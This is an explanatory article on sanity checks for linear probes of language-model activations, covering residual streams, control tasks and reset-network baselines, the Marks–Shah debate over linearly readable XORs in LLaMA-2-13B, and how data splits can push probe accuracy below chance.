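# Sanity checks for probes of token identity and token likelihood in language models

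## Probes, token positions and the need for controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to predict a property of the input. For a language model, the property might be the part of speech of a word, the language of a text, or which word comes last. Probes are a standard way to find out what information the activations contain, since nobody can read them by eye. When a probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the model "has learned information relevant for the property", an interpretation that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes and then criticises.

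A high probe score alone does not show what a network has learned. A probe can do well because the text gives the answer away, or because of something in the dataset or the probe itself, and then a probe on a network that had learned nothing might do about as well. Controls are extra runs used to tell these possibilities apart. A small 2024 experiment, described in the comments under the LessWrong forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, shows why they are needed. (XOR is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true.) The experimenter trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, to detect words added to the end of generated text, then trained the same probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Judging such a comparison requires some idea of what an activation vector already contains.

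### From tokens to one vector per position

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers, or vector, for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, each row has 5,120 numbers. A text of ten tokens becomes ten vectors, one for each position, and the model's final layer also outputs ten vectors.

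What happens in between is the work of the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Neither layer replaces the vector at a position. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L blocks the vector h at a given position is

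h = e + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L)

where e is the token's embedding and a and f are the updates from the attention and feed-forward layers of each block. Because the layers only add, whatever one of them has written stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. The embedding is itself one of the terms, which gives the identity of the token at that position a head start at every depth. Jurafsky and Martin note that the stream usually represents the current token in the early blocks and the following token in the highest ones, since the model's training objective is to predict what comes next.

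The feed-forward layer handles each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel) computes a query vector from the stream at i, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position j up to and including i. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values,

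Σ α_ij v_j, over all j ≤ i,

which a further matrix maps back to the width of the residual stream. The limit j ≤ i comes from a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives them zero weight. Without it, predicting the next token during training would be trivial, because the model could look at it.

In "The kettle is hot", the vector at "kettle" can depend on "The" and "kettle" but not on "hot". The vector at "hot" can depend on all four words. Only the last position has access to the whole input, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that needs the full text. But the last position may not store every token it has access to, because an attention head may copy a lot of information from an earlier position, a little, or none. Elhage and colleagues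 believe that some dimensions of the residual stream at a position are often reserved for information about other tokens, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the stream is the only channel between layers and positions. If the last position holds any information about an earlier token, attention must have moved it there. A probe that reads a token's identity at the token's own position does not need this transfer.

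### A linear probe, worked through

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name, for image classifiers. They suggested thinking of them as thermometers, which take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. For a yes-or-no property the probe is

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

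Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per activation, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". For a property with several possible values, the formula becomes softmax(Wh + b), with one row of W for each value. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model's weights frozen.

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 texts, half ending in "banana" and half in "shed". She runs the model on each text, saves the vector at the last position after some chosen block, and labels it 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed". She sets 200 of the vectors aside and fits w and b to the other 800 by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

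To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vectors have three numbers instead of 5,120, and training ends at w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −0.5. A held-out text with activations (1.2, 0.3, −0.7) gives 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is about 0.83, so the probe predicts "banana". Another with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) gives −1.2 and a probability of about 0.23, so the probe predicts "shed". If 184 of the 200 held-out predictions are right, the held-out accuracy is 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

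A linear probe with 5,120 weights can fit almost any labelling of the 800 training texts, even a random one, so its accuracy on those texts is almost no evidence that a property is linearly readable. If the probe also predicts the property on the 200 held-out texts, the property is linearly readable, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

This hypothetical probe can separate "banana" from "shed" even if the model has learned nothing about what either word means. The two words have different rows in the embedding matrix, those rows enter the residual stream at the position the probe reads, and a plane can always separate two different points.

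### Token identity and likelihood rank

Token identity means which token stands at a given position. Likelihood rank is a token's place when all possible next tokens are ordered from most to least probable by a stated model. At the top of the transformer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. After "She put the kettle on the", an invented model might give these, treating whole words as tokens:

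| Next token | Probability | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.46 | 1 |
| table | 0.21 | 2 |
| counter | 0.12 | 3 |
| fire | 0.07 | 4 |
| floor | 0.03 | 5 |
| all others together | 0.11 | 6 and below |

If the text continues with "table", the token identity at that position is "table" and its likelihood rank is 2. A text search can establish the identity, but the rank depends on the preceding words and on the model doing the ranking. For example, "floor" might well come first after "The plate fell and broke on the", and another model might rank "counter" above "table". Rank also omits the probabilities themselves, so the second-ranked token can be nearly as likely as the first or much less likely.

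The two properties also enter the model differently. A token's embedding encodes its identity from the first step. The model outputs the probabilities that determine the token's rank at the position before it, and the architecture doesn't require the model to record how expected the token was once it arrives. The embedding of "table" is the same whether "table" was a likely continuation or an unlikely one. A probe that predicts rank from the token's own position must therefore rely either on information that attention carried over from earlier positions or on some regularity in the tokens themselves. Such a regularity could well exist, since top-ranked tokens are probably common words more often than tokens ranked hundredth are.

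### What a high score can support

Researchers have taken scores like the 92% above as support for three different claims: that the activations contain the information, that training put it there in this form, and that the model uses it.

Presence is the easiest of these to establish. Activations h carry information about a property z when knowing h reduces uncertainty about z, that is, when the mutual information I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z|h) is above zero, where H is entropy. Held-out accuracy reliably above chance is enough to show this, provided the held-out data are sound. But the network's input text usually determines the property. Alain and Bengio stress that layers never add information about the input. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). (In a transformer this holds for the vectors at all positions taken together. A single position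 can gain information, because attention brings it in from the others.) Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

This is one reason for keeping probes linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it and how complex a decoder must be to recover it. But a linear probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares it to a child's failure to follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, which is little evidence that an adult could not follow them.

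The claim that training put the information there in this form implies that a probe should do worse on the same architecture without the training, even if nobody has tested this. The words "in this form" matter because training can rearrange the information an input contains about itself but cannot add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the danger in time to run.

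Doubts about this claim arose at about the same time in research on image classifiers and on sentence encoders, which are networks that turn sentences into vectors. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of such classifiers, and, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the maps could still look plausible. Researchers who probed sentence encoders began to include untrained encoders for comparison and found that they performed surprisingly well. Belinkov names Conneau and colleagues and Zhang and Bowman, both from 2018, among those who argued for such baselines. The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained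 apparently significant brain activity from a standard analysis. The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism under study, on which the experimenter runs the same analysis.

A probe's score can establish that activations correlate with a property, but not that later layers use that information, because the experimenter fits the probe after the model has been trained and the probe plays no part in the model's predictions. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about which inks the printer had in stock. That information plays no role when someone navigates by the map. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) concludes that the appropriate test of use is a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes whether the model's output changes accordingly.

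### Rival explanations and their controls

Even setting aside whether the model uses a property, a high probe score has at least four possible explanations other than the model having learned that property.

- The input already contains the answer, as it does for "banana" and "shed". To check, the experimenter trains the same probe on a reinitialised model, which has the same architecture but random weights in place of some or all of the learned ones.
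- The probe memorises. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" from the word alone, with no help from anything the model knows about grammar. Hewitt and Liang's control task measures this capacity by giving each word a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising it.
- The data split leaks. If a sentence is in the training set and a near-copy of it is among the held-out texts, the held-out texts are not really new to the probe. The remedy is to keep related texts on the same side of the split, or to draw the two sets independently.
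- The probe reads a correlated property. Yetman discusses this worry for probes of truth, which may pick up some other feature that happened to go with truth in the training statements, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) mentions accurate probes that exploit the format of a task. The control is to balance the suspected property across the labels, or to test on data where the two come apart.

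These controls cannot replace one another. A truth probe that reads some correlate of truth would still show a large gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it as a sign that it does. Such a probe could also beat one trained on a reinitialised model, if the original model's training made the correlate readable.

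## The experiment with generated text and inserted tokens

The LLaMA-2-13B experiment grew out of a disagreement between Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues that looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without labelled examples. When the paper applied CCS to texts ending in "banana" or "shed", the method often separated them by those words instead of by truth. Marks did not see how that was possible. Shah offered an explanation that Marks thought was plainly wrong, and Marks ran experiments to refute it.

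### Why "banana" needed an XOR

CCS works on pairs of texts that differ only in an answer. For a film review, one text ends by giving the review's sentiment as positive and the other ends by giving it as negative. The experimenter runs the model on both. She then shifts and rescales the activations of all the "positive" texts to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and does the same separately for the "negative" texts, so that a linear probe can't simply detect which answer is present. Finally she trains a linear probe p to minimise, over all pairs,

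[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two texts. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The probe's verdict on the review is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. They read activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%. The two other methods then mostly sorted the reviews by their last word. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in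 the probe's random starting values, but in a substantial number of them it sorted the reviews by last word with 100% accuracy. They conclude that all these methods pick out whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

Marks's objection, in the comments on a forum post about the paper, was that both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detects "banana" therefore gives the same output for both, either 1 and 1 or 0 and 0. In both cases the first term of the loss is 1, which is as bad as it can get, so training should steer away from such a probe. Shah replied that the probe had learned something else, namely the XOR of "ends in banana" and "gives the negative answer":

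| Last word | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is zero for every pair and the verdict tracks the last word exactly. This is a special case of a theorem in the paper: for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and reproduces that feature in its verdicts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute the required function. For Shah's explanation to work, the XOR has to be linearly readable from the activations, even after the rescaling has removed the answer word itself. Shah said that it was, based on visualisations that the authors had made but left out of the paper.

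He also suggested that a model might end up this way because storing features a, b and a XOR b along three separate directions makes every yes-or-no function of a and b linearly readable, which could be useful to later layers. He claimed only that this held in the case at hand and would probably recur elsewhere, not that it holds for all features.

Marks argued that the claim was "absolutely bonkers". Suppose that a, b and a XOR b are equally salient, meaning that activations vary by the same amount along each of the three directions. A probe for a that is trained only on texts where b is false will rely equally on the directions for a and a XOR b, because the two have the same value on those texts. On texts where b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy should fall to 50%. Since every new dataset differs from the old one in some feature, probes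 should rarely work on new data, but in practice they often do.

Shah answered that the direction for a would be more salient than the direction for the XOR. Suppose, for example, that activations take the values ±2 along the direction for a and ±1 along the direction for the XOR. The linear probe with the widest margin then weights the two directions 2 to 1, so its scores are ±(4 + 1) = ±5 on the training texts and ±(4 − 1) = ±3 on the new texts. The probe is less confident on the new texts, but its scores always have the right sign.

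### City statements with "Alice" and "Bob"

Marks reported the test in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, published on 3 January 2024. He distrusted the film-review prompts and used data from his own earlier work instead. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had assembled 1,496 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", one true and one false for each city, and another 1,496 with "not" inserted. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, because otherwise a statement ending in "China" would be true more often than false.

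Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three yes-or-no features:

- has_alice: the text starts with "Alice:" and not "Bob:".
- has_not: the text contains "not".
- label: the statement is true.

"Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico." has none of the three, and "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." has all three.

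He read the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, at the position of the final full stop. Every text ends in a full stop, so attention must have brought in whatever the probe finds there. He also took the choice of layer from Marks and Tegmark. They had run the model on two prompts that differed in one word, copied single activation vectors from one run into the other, and recorded how far each copy shifted the model's prediction of "TRUE" versus "FALSE". One influential group of vectors was at the end of the statement, in layers 8 to 14. They hypothesised that the model computes and stores the truth value there, and used the last layer of the group.

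The probes were logistic regressions with 5,120 weights each. Marks trained them on 80% of the statements (roughly 2,400) and tested them on the other 20% (roughly 600).

Marks found linear probes that classified XORs of the features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he looked at, and he conceded that Shah had been right.

Some of these XORs are less surprising than others. The XOR of has_not and label is true exactly when the city is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not", so computing it is obviously useful for evaluating the statement. Marks relied mainly on has_alice XOR has_not, which he had set up to have no natural meaning. Shah later suggested in the thread that even this XOR might be a by-product of something useful, since a model may capture the effect of negation by combining other features with "not". Marks then said that a stronger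 example of a useless XOR was the one that combines whether a text contains "true" or "false" with whether it contains "banana" or "shed".

That pair came from one of two variations in the post. The inputs in that variation were text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In the other, Marks moved the name to the end of the city statement and read the activations at the name. The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect in both variations.

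In another test, he took the negated statements and the statements without "not", and subtracted each group's mean activation from the statements in that group. Both groups then have the same mean, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart. But probes could still read has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label. This makes sense if the XOR has its own direction. In each group, has_alice XOR has_not is true for half the statements and false for the other half, so it averages out of the group's mean, and subtracting that mean doesn't remove it. The rescaling step in CCS does much the same thing to the answer word, so it would also leave the XOR with "banana" intact.

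Shah's guess about salience also held up reasonably well. Marks used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations vary along them. The feature has_not lay along the first direction and has_alice along the third, but their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe that he trained on statements starting with "Alice:" also worked fine on statements starting with "Bob:", although 50% accuracy would have been expected with equal salience. Transfer from statements without "not" to negated ones was worse.

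Marks said in the post that he was using "linearly represents" in a weaker sense than usual, to mean only that an accurate linear probe exists, so his results don't show that LLaMA-2-13B uses the XORs.

### Why 75% is the score to beat

For most balanced yes-or-no features, the baseline for a probe is chance accuracy, 50%. The baseline for an XOR is higher, because a probe that can read the two underlying features scores above 50% even if the activations don't represent the XOR.

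Suppose the activations contain a and b, each along its own direction, and nothing else of relevance. A linear probe then computes a score

s = w₀ + w_a·a + w_b·b

with a and b equal to 0 or 1, and predicts "yes" when s is positive. To get the XOR right on all four combinations it would need

- w₀ < 0, when both features are false
- w₀ + w_a > 0, when only a is true
- w₀ + w_b > 0, when only b is true
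- w₀ + w_a + w_b < 0, when both are true

Adding the second and third conditions gives 2w₀ + w_a + w_b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives 2w₀ + w_a + w_b < 0. These inequalities cannot both hold, so the probe must get at least one combination wrong.

It can get the other three right. With w₀ = −0.5 and w_a = w_b = 1, the scores are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the last has the wrong sign. This probe computes "a or b", which agrees with the XOR except when both features are true. If the four combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 75%.

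The figure depends on that balance. A linear probe can place its error on any of the four combinations, and its accuracy is highest when the error falls on the rarest one. In general, then, the baseline is one minus the share of the rarest combination. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a probe could reach 90% accuracy on an XOR that the model doesn't represent.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the accuracy below 75%, because that figure assumes that a and b are each perfectly readable. If a probe detects a without error but gets b right only 90% of the time, its "or" is right on 90% of the texts where a is false and half of those where a is true, which averages to 70%.

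### The reset network

The model's size might still explain the result. LLaMA-2-13B passes its inputs through dozens of layers with thousands of dimensions each, and most of what the layers compute is nonlinear. Perhaps any network of that size would make the XOR of two readable features readable, even without training.

Marks tested this with a "reset" version of LLaMA-2-13B, which he made by shuffling the values in each weight matrix and vector along the last dimension. He thought this was more principled than drawing new random weights because it erases what the model learned but keeps many of the basic statistics of the weights.

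His description fits two procedures with different effects on the embedding matrix. Applying the same permutation to every row reorders the coordinates of all token vectors in the same way, so the distances between tokens don't change. If each row gets its own permutation, the relations between tokens are also lost.

He then repeated the city experiment on the reset network:

| Feature | LLaMA-2-13B | Reset network |
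|---|---|---|
| has_alice, has_not | readable | still readable |
| has_alice XOR has_not | perfect or nearly perfect | no better than the 75% baseline |
| label (truth) | readable | not readable |

Marks found the first row unsurprising, because the token "Alice" has the same embedding every time it appears, even when that embedding is scrambled. The probe reads the name at the full stop, and attention carries information about it there. A softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, so every attention head in the reset network mixes at least a little of "Alice" into the vector at the full stop. In short sentences built from one template, that was evidently enough for a probe to detect the name. A successful probe for the name in LLaMA-2-13B is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything, even though the probe reads the name many tokens after it appears.

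Both features were readable in the reset network but their XOR was not, so training must contribute something to the XOR's readability beyond the architecture and weight statistics. It is less clear how strongly this result rules out accidents of geometry, because it comes from one shuffling procedure and one pair of features. One commenter built small random networks in which XORs did become readable, provided the input contained many redundant copies of each feature.

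Truth is the clearest of the three cases, because a probe for it succeeds on the trained model and fails on the scrambled one. Marks took the failure to mean that a probe can't solve the truth task by adding up simple cues about which words occur.

### Scores below chance, and the rerun

Readers noticed that some accuracies for the reset network were well under 50%, which should not happen on a balanced yes-or-no task if the probe has merely failed to learn. Marks first suggested that fitting a truth probe to the reset network was like fitting noise. He later worked out that when a small, exactly balanced dataset is split 80/20, if one label is more common in the training set, the other is more common in the test set. One reader proposed drawing both sets with replacement from the full dataset. Marks built a larger dataset of a different kind.

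It had 10,000 inputs, each in four parts:

1. text generated by LLaMA-13B at temperature 0.8
2. one more token, which was either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B
3. "true" or "false"
4. "banana" or "shed"

Temperature controls how closely random sampling follows the model's probabilities. At 0.8, a token with twice the probability of another comes up about 2.4 times as often (2 to the power 1/0.8), so the text is somewhat more predictable than text sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

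With the invented probabilities from the kettle example, one input might be "She put the kettle on the stove true shed". Marks again took the activations at the last token and trained probes to predict three labels.

| Label | What the probe must tell | Distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| has_banana | whether the last token is "banana" or "shed" | none |
| has_true | whether the token before it is "true" or "false" | one token |
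| label | whether the token before that was the most likely or the 100th most likely | two tokens |

This assumes, as Marks did, that the tokeniser encodes each inserted word as a single token. The third label is unrelated to truth, although it has the same name as the truth label in the city experiment.

The probe for has_banana reads the position where "banana" or "shed" enters the network, so it should succeed in almost any network. For has_true, attention has to carry a token's identity forward by one position. For the rank label, attention has to carry some information about how well the token fitted its context, unless the probe can rely on differences between the kinds of token that tend to rank first and those that tend to rank hundredth.

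Marks adapted the first two parts from the "likely" dataset in *The Geometry of Truth*, which he and Tegmark built to check that their truth probes were not just detecting plausible text. They generated passages of up to 100 tokens with LLaMA-13B, ended each with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, and discarded those containing special tokens. The paper gives the temperature as 0.9, but Marks's comment gives 0.8, so he either generated new text or misremembered the setting.

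He posted the accuracies for LLaMA-2-13B and for the reset network as two charts, with a few sentences of comment. He presented the rerun mainly as a check that accuracies far below 50% go away with more data. He was a little surprised that "the model" did so badly on has_true, but then decided this was fine because "true" or "false" was only the second-to-last token. He described the rank label as a feature that is not unambiguously linearly accessible.

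The remark about has_true is hard to reconcile with the post, where Marks reported near-perfect probes for XORs in texts ending with the same two pairs of words. Together, has_banana and its XOR with has_true determine has_true, so if the XOR was readable at the last token, that position must have contained the information about "true" and "false". A *linear* probe might still have been unable to read has_true directly, as in Marks's own experiment with the subtracted means, where XORs with has_not were readable but has_not was not. But nobody subtracted any means here, and it would be odd for a model to make the XOR linearly readable but not the simpler feature.

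A simpler explanation is that "the model" may mean the reset network, since the remark comes directly after that network's chart. If so, the earlier result and the rerun don't conflict, and training would be what makes "true" readable one token later. The length of the texts could explain why has_alice, by contrast, stayed readable in the reset network from much further away. In a city statement of 12 tokens, an attention head that spreads its weight evenly gives "Alice" a weight of one twelfth, and the other eleven tokens barely change from one statement to the next. After 100 tokens of generated text, the same head gives "true" a weight of about one hundredth, and the other hundred tokens are different every time, which makes "true" harder to detect. Marks published his code and data, so anyone with the model weights could check which reading is correct.

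LLaMA-13B chose the tokens and defined their ranks, but Marks probed LLaMA-2-13B, a later model that was trained separately. The two models presumably agree in most cases that a top-ranked token is more likely than one ranked hundredth, so the rank label still separates expected tokens from unexpected ones, though it may not match the rank LLaMA-2-13B would have given them. A probe for this label therefore measures whether the activations reflect likelihood in a general sense, and is a poor test of whether a model keeps a record of its own predictions. The reset network's predictions are scrambled, so the ranks are unrelated to them, and a probe that could read the label there would have to be using regularities in the tokens.

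The inputs were mostly coherent prose, web pages and code generated by the model, not random tokens. Marks calls them "random" because they were sampled. The paper's examples include the opening of a market report on knitted sweaters and a question about installing Django. The rank label needs coherent text, because "most likely next token" would have little meaning without it. Coherence matters less for has_true and has_banana, provided that Marks chose the inserted words independently of the text, because then the text can't help a probe guess them.

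Marks gave little weight to the rerun. He wrote that going further would require features that are clearly readable and not token-level. None of his three labels meets both conditions. A probe can in principle find "banana" or "true" from embeddings alone, and the rank label depends on context but was not clearly readable. The truth of the city statements meets both conditions, but he had only about 3,000 texts for it.

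### Attempts by others

Two other people in the thread reported results of their own, and neither result was as clear as Marks's.

One used an unnamed internal model and a random sample of 100,000 Amazon product reviews. They put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each review, as Marks had done, and probed for the XOR of the name and the sentiment. Accuracy was above 90% on the separate features but no higher than 75% on the XOR, at the best layer. They expressed low confidence in the result.

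At face value, this is a failure to replicate, since 75% is the accuracy that "or" gives when both features are perfectly readable. If sentiment was readable at only slightly more than 90%, the proper baseline is closer to 70%, and the best layer may have contained a weak trace of the XOR. Either way, the accuracy was far below the near-perfect scores on LLaMA-2-13B. The model, the data and one of the features were all different, so it's impossible to tell which of them caused the gap. Sentiment is spread over a whole review, unlike the word "not", and reviews vary much more than city statements do. Marks asked for the dataset and said he might try it on LLaMA-2-13B.

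The other result concerns Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as LLaMA-2-13B. The Pythia models are useful here because their developers released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training. A commenter reported that an XOR probe on Pythia-70m did better than 75% only at the last layer, and only at the checkpoint after 16,000 training steps. The code repository *geometry of truth*, a modified copy of the one that accompanies Marks and Tegmark's paper, adds support for the Pythia checkpoints to test the XOR hypothesis at different points in training.

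If XORs became readable as a regular result of training, we would expect them to stay readable at later checkpoints, or at least at neighbouring ones. A single success among many combinations of layer and checkpoint looks more like chance. The effect may also need a larger model. Someone else in the thread predicted that even small models would score somewhat above 50% on XORs because features interfere with one another. A score between 50% and 75% can't test that prediction, because "or" already explains such a score.

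### A fuller design

The rerun doesn't show whether has_true was hard to read because of its position or because of the words. In all 10,000 inputs, "true" or "false" stood one token before the end, "banana" or "shed" stood at the end, and the ranked token stood before both, so position and content never varied separately. A factorial design, in which every inserted token appears in every position, would separate the two effects.

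Three inserted tokens can appear in six orders, and each token takes one of two values, so there are eight combinations for each order and 48 kinds of input in total. With 10,000 texts for each order, the number Marks used for his single order, each kind of input would have 1,250 examples and the whole dataset would have 60,000. All four combinations of any two features would then be equally common, so the baseline for every XOR would be 75% by construction. The experimenter would run LLaMA-2-13B and the reset network on the same texts, save both models' activations at the last token, and train a separate probe for each feature and each pair of features, in each order and each model. These 72 probes would take little compute to fit once the activations were saved.

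When the ranked token follows "true" or "shed", its rank depends on those words, so the experimenter must insert the tokens from left to right and recompute the ranks for each text. LLaMA-2-13B should do the ranking, since it is the model under study. The generated passages should all have the same length, perhaps with a second set of much shorter ones to test whether long texts obscure the signal in the reset network.

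The informative comparison is between orders. If has_true is easy to read when "true" or "false" comes last, and has_banana becomes hard to read when "banana" or "shed" moves one place back, then distance explains the poor score. If has_true stays hard to read even in the last position, something is wrong with the words, the tokenisation or the code, because the embedding alone should be enough there. If both features remain readable after the move in LLaMA-2-13B but become harder to read in the reset network, the difference between the two models at each distance measures how much training adds to what the architecture carries forward without it.

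## Controls on labels, data splits and sample size

Marks eventually traced the below-chance scores on the reset network to how he had split the data. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single country.

### How a probe can score below chance

Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. A probe that can't read truth but can read the word "India" may learn to give all statements about India whichever label was more common in training, and to guess after a tie. There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements:

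| Test statements | Ways | Left for training | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 10 | 3 true, 5 false | false | 0% |
| both false | 10 | 5 true, 3 false | true | 0% |
| one of each | 25 | 4 true, 4 false | a guess | 50% |

The average is 25/45 × 1/2 = 5/18, or about 28%, and the rule never beats guessing.

An accuracy of 28% is as far from chance as 72%, but it doesn't show that the activations contain information about truth, because the result comes from the exact balance of the full dataset. Someone who knew about the balance could beat chance without any activations by looking at the training labels and guessing the opposite label for each test statement.

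Marks combined the city statements with their negations. A statement and its negation always have opposite labels, so every country had equal numbers of true and false statements.

The negations also cause a more severe problem. "The city of Oslo is in Norway" and "The city of Oslo is not in Norway" differ by one word, so their activations are probably similar when the network hasn't learned what "not" does to a sentence. A probe fitted to one will then tend to give the other the same label, which is always wrong. In a random 80/20 split, 80% of test statements have their negation in the training set. A rule that copies the negation's label when it can, and guesses otherwise, is right 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. Marks split the plain and negated statements separately, so his data had this problem too, unless both splits used the same random order.

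The dataset has four statements about Oslo, which name either Norway or a wrong country, with or without "not". Their truth is the XOR of "names a wrong country" and "lacks 'not'". If a probe can only add up cues from individual words, the inequalities behind the 75% baseline apply, so if it gets three of the four statements right, it must get the fourth wrong. For about half of the test statements (0.8³ = 51%), the other three are all in the training set.

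None of this does much harm when the probe can read truth itself, as it can in LLaMA-2-13B, because truth predicts the training labels better than any word does. The below-chance scores therefore appear mainly where the probe has no better predictor than individual words.

### Below-chance results in statistics and neuroscience

The same effect is known from cross-validation, which splits the data into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single example. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, noted that a classifier that always predicts the majority label of its training set gets 0% accuracy under leave-one-out if the two labels are equally common. Holding out a positive example leaves the negatives in the majority, and vice versa.

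Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, worked out the general case. If N examples have labels 0 or 1 with mean μ, then holding out example j leaves a training set with mean label

(Nμ − y_j) / (N − 1)

The mean of the training labels is lower by 1/(N − 1) when the held-out label y_j is 1 than when it is 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A dummy model that ignored the inputs and returned the negative of the training mean had an AUROC of 1, the maximum. On random features and labels, ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. Logistic regression did worst because its predictions stayed closest to the training mean. With strong regularisation, which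 pushes predictions further towards the mean, its AUROC fell to 0.

A shift of 1/(N − 1) is tiny, but it can still change the AUROC under leave-one-out, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and leave-one-out pools scores from N separately trained models. Marks used a single split and measured accuracy, so this version of the effect can't explain his results. Small samples can't explain them either. In simulations on pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that a plain train/test split gave chance performance on average, whatever the sample size. To fall well below chance on a single split, a probe needs something in the inputs that links test examples to training examples with the opposite label, as "India" and "Oslo" do.

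In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) constructed an example of such a link from brain imaging. A volunteer is scanned in four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two of the runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second, whatever the condition. Over all four runs, A and B have the same average, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. If a run in which A came first is held out, the remaining measurements are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens in every fold, so the accuracy is 0%.

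Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the variables of the experimental design instead of the data. In their example, a classifier given only the trial number also scores 0%, which identifies the cause. For the city statements, one could train the probe on only the country name. If it scores below 50%, the split is the problem.

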